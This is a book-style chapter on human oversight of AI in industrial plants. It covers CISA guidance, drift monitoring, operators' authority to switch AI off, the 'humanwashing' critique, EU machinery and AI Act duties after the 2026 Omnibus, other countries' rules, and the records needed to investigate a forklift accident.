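In some processes no person could act in time. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, accept full automation for balancing loads on a power grid within milliseconds, provided that system design and safeguards ensure functional safety. They favour human supervision for steady operation and predictive maintenance, and human approval for decisions with severe consequences, such as restoring service after a failure. In a crisis, they would have people set the goals and limits within which the AI works. They also draw on ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on whether people can observe an AI system, take over control and verify that the takeover works.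 They base their scheme on standards and earlier research and do not test it. Its deciding factors are speed and consequences, which a plant could apply to every function on its list.

### What the joint guidance recommends

CISA and its partner agencies favour more human involvement. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and write that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety". For AI that only gives advice, they suggest putting its recommendations through the plant's existing change-approval procedure. They urge more caution where AI acts on the process directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If the AI actively updates the control logic, they say a person should have to step in at points set by safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state.

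The guidance also recommends that owners prepare by keeping an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, logging inputs and outputs, and defining a known good state to which they can restore the system. They should add the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to their existing safety and incident procedures. Erroneous alarms should be rare and come with enough context to act on, according to a fictional example about a generator.

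CISA is firmer about keeping language models out of safety decisions, because they can generate plausible but false information. This separation is harder to maintain in practice. If an operator has three minutes to respond to an alarm and asks an assistant whether it is genuine, the operator formally makes the decision, but the assistant's answer may determine it. A cautious plant would use the assistant to draft shift notes but not to help respond to alarms.

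The guidance sets no minimum response time. A vessel with its only alarm at 90°C could have a human on the loop, a log, an inventory and a written bypass procedure, and still leave the operator 100 seconds for a task that takes three minutes. An owner who follows the guidance therefore also has to calculate whether the operator has enough time to respond.

### The operator's watch and the engineers' watch

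The operator monitors one vessel as it runs, while engineers check whether the model still fits the plant. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls the first real-time oversight and the second systemic oversight, which includes looking for drift over many tasks and retraining the model. The two groups may also have different standards for whether a model works. According to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running AI systems, technical teams may judge a model by its overall statistics, while domain specialists may check whether individual results cross an operating threshold.

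Suppose the AI predicts the vessel's temperature one minute ahead. Its errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5°C. An engineer's chart shows the average error of each hour's 25 predictions. If the errors are independent, that average should nearly always stay within

$$3\times\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{25}}=0.3\,^{\circ}\mathrm{C}$$

of zero. Now scale builds up in the cooling coil and shifts the errors by 0.4°C. The chart has an 84 per cent chance of flagging this within the first hour. An operator who sees errors of half a degree all day would probably not notice it for weeks. But if a single prediction is wrong by 6°C, it moves the hour's average by only 0.24°C, which the chart treats as normal. Only someone watching the vessel, or an alarm on individual readings, will catch it. (Successive errors on a real vessel tend to resemble each other, so the engineer would need wider limits.)

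This check works because the true temperature arrives a minute after the prediction. Engineers can't check a bearing-fault detector this way until somebody opens the pump, so they depend on operators to record what each alarm turned out to be. Engineers also need to tell operators what they find. If the chart shows drift on a Friday afternoon, the night shift needs to know before the engineer goes home, even if retraining the model will take a month.

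### Who may switch the AI off

An override that costs production is harder to use. Suppose the AI saves €40 an hour in energy, and an operator doesn't like what it is doing with the valve. Two hours without it cost €80. If a ruined batch costs €20,000, switching off pays as soon as it lowers the chance of ruin by more than

$$\frac{80}{20{,}000}=0.4\%$$

in absolute terms. But the operator may have to explain the €80 on Monday, and can't prove that the batch would otherwise have been ruined. A crew that answers for its output will therefore tend to leave the AI on for too long. The figure counts only the risk that switching off removes, so if manual control spoils one batch in 100 by itself, the operator needs a much better reason.

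In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A production bonus can undermine the overseer's intentions while leaving the other three conditions intact. In *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) argue that telling workers how uncertain an AI system is achieves nothing if they lack the authority to act on that information.

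CISA wants buyers to specify when AI features can be turned off, "with control given to the operator". The document is addressed to "owners and operators" of infrastructure, so "operator" most likely means the company. The company still has to decide who on the shift may turn the features off.

For AI that controls a process, a sensible rule would let any qualified operator who has practised the fallback switch the AI off immediately, without asking permission, and explain afterwards. A production manager could ask for the AI to be switched back on, but could not order it until someone who is not responsible for that shift's output had checked why it was switched off. The rule would not cover protective functions such as a forklift's automatic braking.

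The right to stop the AI should also be separate from the right to change its goals. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed ten managers at service companies, mostly about pricing, credit and marketing. A data science director at a retail chain described an algorithm that maximised profit margins when shop managers needed to clear excess stock, so staff had to change the model directly. That freedom is reasonable in a shop, but on the vessel it would let a manager who is behind schedule raise the temperature at which the alarm sounds.

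### The "humanwashing" critique

EU law requires human oversight of some AI systems (see the next chapter), and suppliers commonly promise a "human in the loop". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that this phrase creates an unwarranted sense of safety. It compares the phrase's use to greenwashing, in which companies use flattering environmental language to hide uncomfortable facts.

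Wilson and colleagues think the metaphor of a person "in the loop" blurs the difference between knowing about a decision and controlling it. In early diagrams of supervised robots, information flowed from sensors to a person, and instructions flowed back to the motors. In everyday speech, someone who is "kept in the loop" receives information but normally need not act on it. Most deployed decision systems, such as one that advises on which patients to treat first, lack the return path for instructions shown in the early diagrams.

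By that account, the phrase suits industrial control better than most uses of AI. The vessel has a real loop, because a temperature reading comes in and a valve command goes back out. But the loop doesn't show that a person can intervene in time. The vessel with its alarm at 90°C has a loop, a button and a trained operator, so its supplier could truthfully advertise human oversight. Wilson and colleagues tell readers to ask what effect the human has and whether any research demonstrates it. This vessel would fail the first of those tests.

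The label "human-in-the-loop" also doesn't show whether the person or the AI is in control. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that in many systems described this way, a person is in control and the AI assists. At Yokkaichi, the label could cover both the six months when the AI assisted operators who typed in the valve positions and the 35 days of automatic control, when the AI ran the column and people stood by.

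Wilson and colleagues support their case with a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks and where the AI was better than the people. This does not justify Wilson and colleagues' inference that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. Suppose a person is right 80 per cent of the time, the AI 90 per cent and the two together 87 per cent. If a better AI is right 95 per cent of the time and the two together 91 per cent, the shortfall against the AI alone grows from three points to four, but the outcome still improves. The review is good evidence that adding a person does not automatically help, which is enough to support the critique.

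Researchers also appear to describe oversight differently from the people who do it. Pereira and colleagues report that Clemmensen and colleagues reviewed 60 papers, interviewed industry practitioners, and found systematic differences between the literature's account of trust, oversight and control and the practitioners' experience. Pereira and colleagues' short summary does not describe these differences, so a plant has reason to doubt the literature but cannot tell from the summary what to do differently. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, suggests a cause: most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks.

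The word "oversight" is unclear even to people who do the work. The managers in Salgado-Criado's study used it for anything from making decisions to handling exceptions. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants who were asked to oversee an AI that graded tests began by grading all the tests themselves, and later realised they could not finish. These examples come from offices and education, but an operator with 40 control loops could easily make the same mistake if told to "oversee the AI" instead of being given a feasible task, such as comparing two temperatures when a particular alarm sounds.

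### Supervision that can work

Gaube and colleagues accept that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible without giving them the means to prevent harm. They still think oversight can work if an organisation assigns it deliberately and provides the skills, tools and time. They distinguish three levels of ambition for oversight. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, a person finds inadequate behaviour by the AI and decides whether to override it. The most demanding level is synergy, in which people and AI together do better than either alone.

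This is a good answer to the evidence from Vaccaro and colleagues, which concerns synergy. A plant may need only the first two levels. Suppose the AI alone handles 995 of 1,000 batches correctly and overheats the other five. With a supervisor, only one batch overheats, but 14 are slowed down needlessly, leaving 985 handled correctly. The supervisor therefore reduces the number of correct batches by ten but prevents four dangerous failures. Whether that is worth 14 slow batches depends on how overheating affects the people nearby.

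Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, which they call the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. It gives staff evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This could plausibly keep staff thinking, but only a trial that includes bad options would show how often they reject them.

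A plant can also move in stages from having operators approve the system's proposals to having them supervise it. One practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) supports keeping people in the loop in the energy industry at first, then gradually taking them out as confidence in the system grows. Yokkaichi followed roughly this path. A record of rejected proposals would help show whether that confidence is justified.

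The case for supervision rests mostly on frameworks and design reasoning, but a plant can test its own supervision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends measuring how well oversight works in practice. For the vessel, an instructor could send a simulated 80°C alarm to the control room on 20 ordinary shifts, without warning, and time each response against the five-minute limit. Failures would show the plant what to fix. Twenty successes would be encouraging but would not justify removing the independent safety system, because a crew that misses the limit one time in eight would still pass all 20 drills about 7 per cent of the time.

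## Legal duties to inform, train and keep people in control

The laws below mostly govern what a machine maker must build and document before the sale, and what an employer must tell and teach people afterwards. None of them would require a plant to run those 20 drills.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It binds machine makers, importers and dealers in every member state. Dealers may keep selling machines that reached the market under the old directive before that date. The new rules also do not apply to machines already in use, so an operator in 2040 could still be driving a forklift with a manual written under the old directive.

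An employer, or anyone else, who changes a machine in a way its maker did not plan takes on the maker's legal duties, even unintentionally, if the change makes the machine dangerous enough to need new protective devices and changes to its safety controls. For example, a warehouse could well take on these duties if it raises its forklifts' top speed from 3 to 4 m/s and then needs a longer-range detector. The maker's own software updates do not count as such a change if the maker planned them.

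### What the maker has to tell people

The regulation covers assemblies with a drive and at least one moving part, including packaged pumps and forklifts. It covers software sold on its own only if the software performs a safety function, so it normally does not cover a program that recommends temperatures for a chemical reactor.

Makers must first try to design out a hazard, then add protective measures, and only then inform users of the remaining risks and indicate whether operators need particular training. A maker therefore can't lawfully replace a feasible guard with a warning in the manual.

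The manual must describe the machine and its intended use, the remaining risks, what to do in a breakdown and, if necessary, how to train operators. It must also specify spare parts that affect operators' health and safety, which for a forklift camera should include the replacement sensor. Makers may supply the manual in digital form if users can print it and save it for use during a breakdown. They must still give a free paper copy within a month to any buyer who asks for one at the time of purchase. Sales brochures must not contradict the manual on safety, so makers can't claim in a brochure that a camera detects everyone if they state in the manual that it doesn't.

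No item on the list requires the maker to mention AI, give an error rate or name the conditions it tested. A camera that often misses crouching people surely leaves a risk that the manual has to describe, but "the system may not detect all persons" might satisfy an inspector. The list is far stricter about noise. If the noise at the operator's position exceeds 70 dB(A), the maker must state the level, its uncertainty, how the machine was running during the measurement and the method used. If similar rules applied to detecting people, the manual would give the share of people the camera detects, the uncertainty in that figure and the lighting during the test.

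A machine must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and keep that information easily accessible at all times. A forklift driver should therefore be able to find out which version of the braking software is running. This duty probably does not cover the compressor's bearing warning, because the compressor is safe without it.

### Machines that change their own behaviour

The European Union also requires a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" that works with varying degrees of autonomy to communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, where relevant, such as "what it is going to do and why". This comes close to requiring that operators be aware of the machine's current state. At Yokkaichi, for example, a screen might show "Closing the steam valve by 4 points because rain is cooling the column".

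The "why" is the difficult half. A designer can have the software produce a comprehensible reason for any valve movement, but with a learned model it is hard to know whether that reason is the true one. The regulation requires comprehensible communication and has no test for whether the explanation is correct. The duty is also owed to operators only, a group that includes people who install, maintain or clean the machine but not everyone nearby. The water-cart driver in Western Australia, who most needed to know that the truck would turn right, was not one of the truck's operators. (Other provisions protect bystanders, but by detecting them or keeping them out.)

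The risk assessment for a machine that learns must cover any change in behaviour that the maker foresees at the time of sale. Neither the machine nor an operator may alter settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The machine must stay within its defined task and space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

Self-driving vehicles must have a supervisory function and must not run when it is inactive. The supervisor, who may be remote, must get a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and an alert when a danger requires intervention. Under such a rule, a supervisor in Perth would need a warning of the wet road at Jimblebar as well as a map of the trucks. The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the area, directly or through cameras. There is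 no limit on how many machines one person may supervise and no minimum time to respond. However, the vehicle's own control system must perform the safety functions whatever the supervisor orders, so people's safety should not depend on how quickly the supervisor responds.

Some older-sounding requirements may support oversight as much as the new ones. Makers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is hard to reconcile with a design that relies on an operator watching a controller for eight hours in case it fails. An emergency stop must back up other protection, never replace it. Releasing the stop button must not restart the machine.

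### Who checks the machine before the sale

Most makers assess their own machines, but a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a member state has approved, must assess a short list of products. The list includes safety components and systems built into machines that perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". For built-in systems, the notified body examines only the system, not the whole machine.

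The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A narrow reading covers only models that keep learning in use, and few models do. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, favours a broader reading that considers what the system can do, not only when it learns. This reading could include a model that stopped learning before delivery.

The narrow reading fits the wording better. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), as adopted, refers to machinery that can learn to perform new actions and to an "intended evolution of its behaviour". A frozen person detector does not learn or evolve. Intertek also sells the assessments that a broad reading would require. But safety is a reason to prefer the broad reading, because a frozen network can miss a pedestrian for reasons that no inspector could find by reading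 its code.

Makers won't get an official answer before the regulation applies unless the Commission hurries. The Commission's expert group approved the first four chapters of a guide on 5 November 2026, according to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software. Those chapters cover cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. In October the editors had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The guide will not be binding, so a court could read the law differently.

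### What changed in July 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI from 2024, was going to apply to many of the same machines. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" AI. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that the law requires a third party to assess. Its provider, usually the developer or the machine maker, must manage risks, test the system, write instructions that cover its accuracy and known limits, and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers have their own duties under Article 26.

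The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026 and took machinery out of this arrangement. Only a few provisions of the AI Act still apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, chiefly the test for what is high-risk and the rules on trials in real conditions. The Commission must instead write the main requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that amend a law's technical parts.

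The delegated acts have to reflect the AI Act's requirements on:

- risk management, training data, technical documentation and logging
- instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- the maker's quality management and record-keeping
- monitoring after the sale, and reports of serious incidents

They must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The same new date applies to high-risk AI in products that stayed under the AI Act, such as lifts and pressure equipment, so the transfer itself does not delay protection. The general postponement delays it by a year, from 2 August 2027.

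The Commission would have to adopt the delegated act by early April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline, because Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can take two more. Makers would want the text long before then. If the Commission is late, only the general machinery rules will apply to high-risk AI in machinery, without the AI Act's requirements or their replacements. Makers who want to start early can follow the harmonised standards for the AI Act, once these exist, and authorities will presume that their AI complies.

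### The deployer's duties that did not move

The delegated acts do not have to reflect Article 26. It would fit poorly in them anyway, because they can only amend the part of the Machinery Regulation on design and construction, and employers do not design or build the machines. As worded, the amended AI Act also no longer applies Article 26 directly to high-risk AI in machinery.

Employers still have duties under workplace safety law. An EU directive of 1989 on safety and health at work, and another of 2009 on work equipment, oblige every member state to impose them. The closest matches are:

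| Deployer's duty under Article 26 | Closest duty under workplace safety law | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Use the AI according to its instructions | Choose equipment that suits the work and keep it safe | Little |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Train workers when new equipment or technology arrives, during working hours | Authority to stop the AI, except in serious and imminent danger |
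| Monitor the AI and tell the provider about risks | Maintain equipment and, in some cases, inspect it | A report back to the maker |
| Tell workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work | Consult them about new technology and inform them of risks | Any need to mention that it is AI |

The written rules therefore cover training well. The 2009 directive also requires employers to give workers usable information about foreseeable abnormal situations and lessons from experience with the equipment. An employer who learns that a forklift's camera works poorly in a dim aisle has to tell the drivers. But employers can pass on only what they know, and neither directive requires developers to share their test results with them.

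The law covers operators' authority to intervene less well. Under the 1989 directive, an employer may not penalise workers for acting to avoid serious and imminent danger, unless they were careless or negligent. That protects an operator who stops a vessel heating towards 95°C, but probably not one who switches off the AI because a valve is moving strangely and later has to explain an €80 loss.

Article 26 would have required employers to tell drivers before a high-risk AI system came into use. Of the losses in the table, this one (last row) affects operator awareness most directly. An employer can satisfy the 1989 directive by explaining that the new trucks brake for pedestrians, without saying how. An earlier chapter argued that drivers need to know how a system behaves and what its limits are more than they need to know that it is AI, so the loss matters less than it may seem, but it does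 remove one of the few duties to tell operators that AI is present.

Member states could close these gaps. Under Article 5 of the Machinery Regulation, they may set rules to protect workers who use machinery, provided that the rules do not lead to changes to the machine that are incompatible with the Regulation. For instance, a government could require employers to name the people on each shift who may switch off a learning controller.

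### Safety component or optimisation?

The Omnibus also changed which AI counts as a safety component. A component performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to the preamble, the provider determines that purpose. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, convenience, automation or quality control does not qualify.

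Under the law's next paragraph, however, AI "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety" counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose. A supplier therefore can't exempt a braking system from the rules just by calling it "driver assistance".

When a failure endangers someone remains an open question. A better test than the supplier's description is what happens when the AI fails while people are using it in foreseeable ways, and the Machinery Regulation already obliges makers to consider foreseeable misuse. Once a driver or manager starts to rely on a camera to detect pedestrians, a missed pedestrian can create danger. Without that reliance, a supplier may be right to argue that the failure only takes away a benefit, because the driver is supposed to be looking anyway.

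The two laws also define "safety component" differently. The Machinery Regulation limits the term to components that a company sells separately, while under the AI Act it can be any part of a product. A camera system that a forklift maker develops and builds into its own forklifts is therefore a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation.

### A softer duty to teach AI literacy

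Since February 2025 the AI Act has also required providers and deployers of any AI, high-risk or not, to take measures on their staff's AI literacy. At first these measures had to ensure a sufficient level, as far as possible. The European Union now requires only measures "to support the development of AI literacy", suited to people's knowledge and the context, and explicitly does not require employers to guarantee any individual's level. It says it changed the rule because of the burden on firms, especially small ones. The Commission must publish examples of how to comply.

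The old wording may not have helped operators much more. An employer could probably have met it with a general course that never mentioned the machine. The new wording still refers to the context of use, so an employer who gave pump operators an hour of training on chatbots but none on the pump would have a weak case for compliance.

Read literally, the AI Act's literacy duty also covers the wrong systems. High-risk AI in machinery is exempt from most of the Act, including the literacy article, but other AI in machinery is not. An employer would then have to support AI literacy among people who use a harmless energy-advice tool, but not among forklift drivers whose lives depend on a high-risk person detector. Legislators can hardly have intended this. It may make little difference in practice, because workplace law requires forklift training anyway and most employers would run one course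 for everybody.

### Three products under the rules

A forklift's person detector shows how much can turn on details that a driver never sees. Assume that it brakes the truck, so that it clearly performs a safety function:

| Version of the detector | Who assesses it before sale | Does it get the coming high-risk requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| Goes on learning in the warehouse | A notified body | Yes |
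| Fixed model, sold separately to truck makers | The maker, if it follows specific harmonised standards that cover everything relevant; otherwise a notified body | Probably |
| Fixed model, developed and built in by the truck maker | The truck maker | Probably not |

The second version is on the regulation's list because it is a protective device that detects people. The preamble to the Omnibus suggests that it stays in the high-risk class even if its maker uses standards to avoid a notified body. The third version seems to be outside that class. An ordinary forklift is not on the list, the detector is not a separate product, and on the narrow reading a model that no longer learns is not self-evolving. No law then requires a third-party assessment, and that requirement is one of the two conditions for high-risk status.

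A pedestrian is in equal danger from all three. The detector in the last row is still regulated, because the truck maker has to assess the risks, disclose those that remain and make the control system reliable. But if this reading is right, the new duties on training data, accuracy and human oversight would not apply to what may be a very common arrangement. The Commission could correct this by adding such detectors to the list, which it has the power to amend.

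The set-point adviser, which recommends 182°C instead of 185°C to save energy, is not high-risk as long as an operator enters the value and a separate system cuts off the heat in time. Its sole purpose is optimisation, and its failure would cost money. The main duties left are AI literacy and ordinary workplace training. If the plant later lets the adviser write its own set points to a reactor that can run away, and no independent system would stop it, a bad recommendation could injure someone and the exclusion would no longer apply. Whether the adviser becomes high-risk then depends on whether the equipment must undergo a third-party assessment. If the adviser is a safety component of pressure equipment that needs one, the AI Act applies to it in full.

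Suppose the third product is a model that a grid company uses to disconnect a power line when the model predicts dangerous overheating. The model is not part of a machine that someone sells. The AI Act lists safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water as high-risk in their own right, so the Omnibus's transfer of machinery does not affect them. The duties for these components start on 2 December 2027.

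Operators get the most from the law here. The provider has to state the model's accuracy and the circumstances that could make it dangerous. The provider also has to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias, which the AI Act names. The grid company has to choose overseers with the training and authority to do this, and tell control-room staff beforehand that they will be working with high-risk AI. The required oversight depends on the risk and the context, so a relay that must act within milliseconds does not need a person to approve each action.

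Even here, a company can avoid the duties for years. A supplier that put the first unit of a model on the market before December 2027 can keep selling the same design, and the rules apply only once the design changes significantly. A supplier might therefore delay an improvement that would make its product subject to the whole law. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

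### Double assessment and the workers' side

Machine makers reasonably complained that a camera that stops a forklift for pedestrians would come under two laws with different definitions, standards and requirements for the bodies that assess it. The standards for the AI Act were also late, so makers could not be sure what compliance meant. About 98 per cent of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized. If extra compliance work costs €40,000, a firm that sells 8,000 trucks adds €5 to the price of each, but one that builds 40 special-purpose trucks adds €1,000.

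According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from a French body that deals with occupational risks, a manufacturer should no longer need one assessment of the AI component under the AI Act and another of the complete machine. This saves work if makers would otherwise have done both. But the AI Act already made its requirements part of the product's ordinary assessment, and let makers merge the paperwork on risk and quality management. The duplication came more from having to satisfy two sets of rules than from two full inspections. Guidance and timely standards might have removed much of it without changing how the AI Act applies to machinery.

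Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues from the workers' side that AI now does safety-critical work that mechanical guards or human judgement used to do. Because a failure can seriously injure or kill people, it considers strict requirements necessary, not an administrative burden. The article describes the decision to take machinery out of the AI Act's main regime as deeply concerning, and calls for failures to remain traceable and human oversight possible.

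Suppose, to test the objection, that a warehouse buys a forklift in September 2028 with a detector that counts as high-risk, and the detector misses a pedestrian in a dim aisle. Under the old arrangement, the maker would have had to disclose known problems with poor light, and the employer would have had to monitor the system, report problems to the maker and tell the drivers about the system before the first trip. Under the new arrangement, the delegated acts should restore the maker's duties, while the employer's duties depend on workplace safety law, which has the gaps described above. If the delegated acts are late or vague, the driver will get less protection from both sets of duties than under the old arrangement.

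The objection is strong on timing and on the employer's duties, but weaker on the maker's duties, because the Omnibus lists what the Commission has to carry over and requires consistent protection. EUROGIP takes a middle position, which seems right, that the legislator meant to rearrange the duties rather than abolish them and that the result depends on what the delegated acts contain. The move could also help operators, because one set of machinery rules, applied by inspectors who know forklifts, could produce a better manual than two sets that the maker's lawyers reconcile on paper.

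### Outside the European Union

Elsewhere, the binding duties are mostly general ones that predate machine learning, and the documents that deal with AI in plants are mostly voluntary:

| Place | Binding | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | General duties to inform, train and supervise workers; suppliers' duty to inform | HSE's approach to AI |
| South Korea | Advance notice of high-impact AI, and duties to manage and oversee it | Ministry guidelines on applying the law |
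| Japan | General duty to give workers safety education | Guidelines on AI reliability in plants |
| United States | General duty to remove recognised hazards; specific training rules | The CISA guidance on operational technology |

The Omnibus does not apply in Great Britain, according to a government memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. The EU Machinery Regulation and the part of the Omnibus that amends it do apply in Northern Ireland, according to a second document from the Assembly. From 2028, a forklift sold in Belfast may therefore have to meet AI requirements that do not apply to the same forklift sold in Glasgow.

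Great Britain relies on the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to provide information, instruction, training and supervision so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE expects employers to assess and control the risks of AI like any other risk. Under the Act, suppliers of work equipment must also give adequate information about the use for which they designed or tested it, and must revise that information when they learn of a serious risk. The duty to revise suits embedded AI well, since a supplier who discovers that its detector misses people in a new kind of high-visibility jacket can't wait for the next edition of the manual to warn users. It covers only serious risks, so a change that made a pump detector slightly less sensitive would probably not trigger it.

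South Korea is the only country of the four with a binding duty to disclose that AI is present. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies that provide products or services using high-impact AI to notify users of this in advance. They must also manage risks, provide for human oversight and, as far as technically possible, be able to explain the AI's results. High-impact areas include energy supply, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport, but general factory machinery is not listed as a category of its own. In law, the user is whoever receives the product. For a water company, that is most naturally the company itself, so the notice may never reach the control room.

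Japan has written the most specific advice for process plants. Its *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety*, which three government bodies issued in 2020 and revised in 2021, help plant owners and AI suppliers agree on what a model has to achieve and how to check it. Owners and suppliers first identify what the plant needs in use, then derive the performance the AI must reach, and then set requirements for its data and development. Following these steps would have revealed the pump detector's weakness at low speed if someone had mentioned that the plant slows its pumps at night. Plants are not legally required to follow the guidelines.

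The United States has no federal workplace safety standard specifically for AI. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The word "recognised" weakens this duty for learned models, because an employer may plausibly not have known about a failure that nobody had documented.

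Some older American rules are more useful because they are specific. Forklift drivers need training on the type of truck they will drive and on their own workplace, with a refresher when they change to a different type or when conditions change in a way that could affect safety. An agency driver who moves from trucks that brake for pedestrians to trucks that only warn should arguably get a refresher. Plants with large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals must review changes to their technology, equipment and procedures, and must inform and train the affected operators before starting up the changed process. A new version of a model seems to count as such a change if it makes a controller behave differently. If it does count, this binding rule from 1992 already requires a briefing for every affected operator before the update goes live, which few suppliers of embedded AI offer.

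## Who answers for an error and how it is investigated

Duties to inform and train apply before anything goes wrong. After an accident, working out what failed and who should pay often depends on what the machine recorded.

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse worker is crouching beside a pallet to read a label when a forklift comes down the aisle at 3 m/s. Its camera system should brake for people, but it doesn't. The driver starts to react 3.5 m from the worker, the brakes act a second later, and the truck hits the worker at about 2.4 m/s and breaks his leg.

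The supervisor's form has one line for the cause, and she writes "driver not looking". She may be right. The worker came into view at 6 m and a driver needs 4.5 m to stop, so the driver had half a second to start reacting, and started too late. But the camera system needs only 2.4 m, so it had 1.2 seconds, and nobody has yet asked why the truck did not brake.

### The records an investigator needs

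Five causes would look much the same to a witness in the aisle:

| Possible cause | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Sensor failure | The saved images are black, blurred or frozen |
| Model error | The images are sharp and show the worker, but the model scores him below the braking threshold |
| Poor installation | The camera points too low, so the worker enters the picture only 1.5 m from the truck |
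| Missing training | The display read "WARNING ONLY", and the driver's training file never mentions that mode |
| Operator error | The driver knew the mode and the site rules, and was looking at a phone |

More than one of these can be true. To find out which are, an investigator needs six records from the last few seconds: the camera images, the model version and its threshold, the model's outputs, the active mode, the warnings on the display, and what the driver did with the pedals and switches. The installer's report, the maintenance record and the training file provide the remaining evidence.

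The clocks on the recording devices have to agree. If the camera's clock runs half a second behind the pedal recorder's, a driver who reacted in time may appear to have reacted too late.

A missed detection can't trigger a recording, because the detector's output is the same as for an empty aisle. The truck has to record all the time, overwriting old images, and save the last 30 seconds when it jolts, stops hard or someone presses a button. At ten images a second and 100 kB an image, each saved clip takes 30 MB, so storage costs are not a good reason to leave this out.

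If the model is fixed, the investigator can rerun the saved images through the same version and should get the same scores. The investigator can also put a crouching dummy in the same aisle, in the same light, and drive the truck towards it 20 times. If the truck fails to brake in 14 of those runs, it often fails in these conditions, and the maker could have found the problem with the same cheap test. If the model keeps learning during use, the replay needs a copy of its parameters from the time of the accident. In either case, an overnight update could destroy the evidence, so the truck should stay offline and out of service until someone has copied its memory.

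### What the law makes a machine record

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires machines to collect evidence of any change to their software or settings, authorised or not. It also sets two retention periods, and the AI Act adds a third:

| Record | Which machines | Kept for | Who can demand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data on interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after the sale | All | Five years after the upload | A national authority that gives reasons |
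| Data on the safety system's decisions | Those with self-evolving behaviour | One year after collection | A national authority that gives reasons |
| Automatic event logs (AI Act) | High-risk AI | At least six months | A national authority that gives reasons |

The word "intervention" probably means intervention in the software, as it does elsewhere in the regulation, rather than a driver hitting the brake. If so, and if "self-evolving" is read narrowly to exclude models that no longer learn, a forklift whose person detector no longer learns must record which software version it runs but need not record any of the detector's decisions. Five of the six records would exist only if the maker or the buyer wanted them.

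The AI Act's logging requirements will apply to machinery only through the delegated acts due by August 2028. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out, the articles these acts must reflect include the provider's duty to keep logs but not Article 26, which also requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The deployer's duty may be the more useful of the two, because the truck's memory is in the employer's building.

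The last column does not include the worker, the driver or the employer. Under the Machinery Regulation, the two logs exist "exclusively" to show an authority that the machine complies. That wording may protect drivers from a manager who wants to count their hard stops, but a maker could also cite it against an injured worker who asks for the data. A court would have to decide whether it blocks an order to disclose the data in a civil case. An employer can avoid the argument by securing the right to export the 30 seconds before any collision in the purchase contract, and by agreeing with the drivers' representatives on any other uses of the data.

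### Four kinds of responsibility

The same accident can lead to four separate proceedings, which ask different questions:

| | Who answers | Main question | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace discipline | The driver | Did the driver break a rule that he or she knew? | Warning or dismissal |
| Employer's safety duties | The employer | Did it assess the risk, train people and maintain the truck? | Orders, fines |
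| Criminal liability | The driver, managers or a company | Did someone commit an offence, to the criminal standard of proof? | Fine or prison |
| Product liability | The companies that made or imported the truck and its parts | Did a defect cause the injury? | Compensation |

The answers can differ without contradicting one another. A driver who was on the phone may deserve a warning even if the camera was defective, and the worker may deserve compensation from the maker even if nobody committed a crime.

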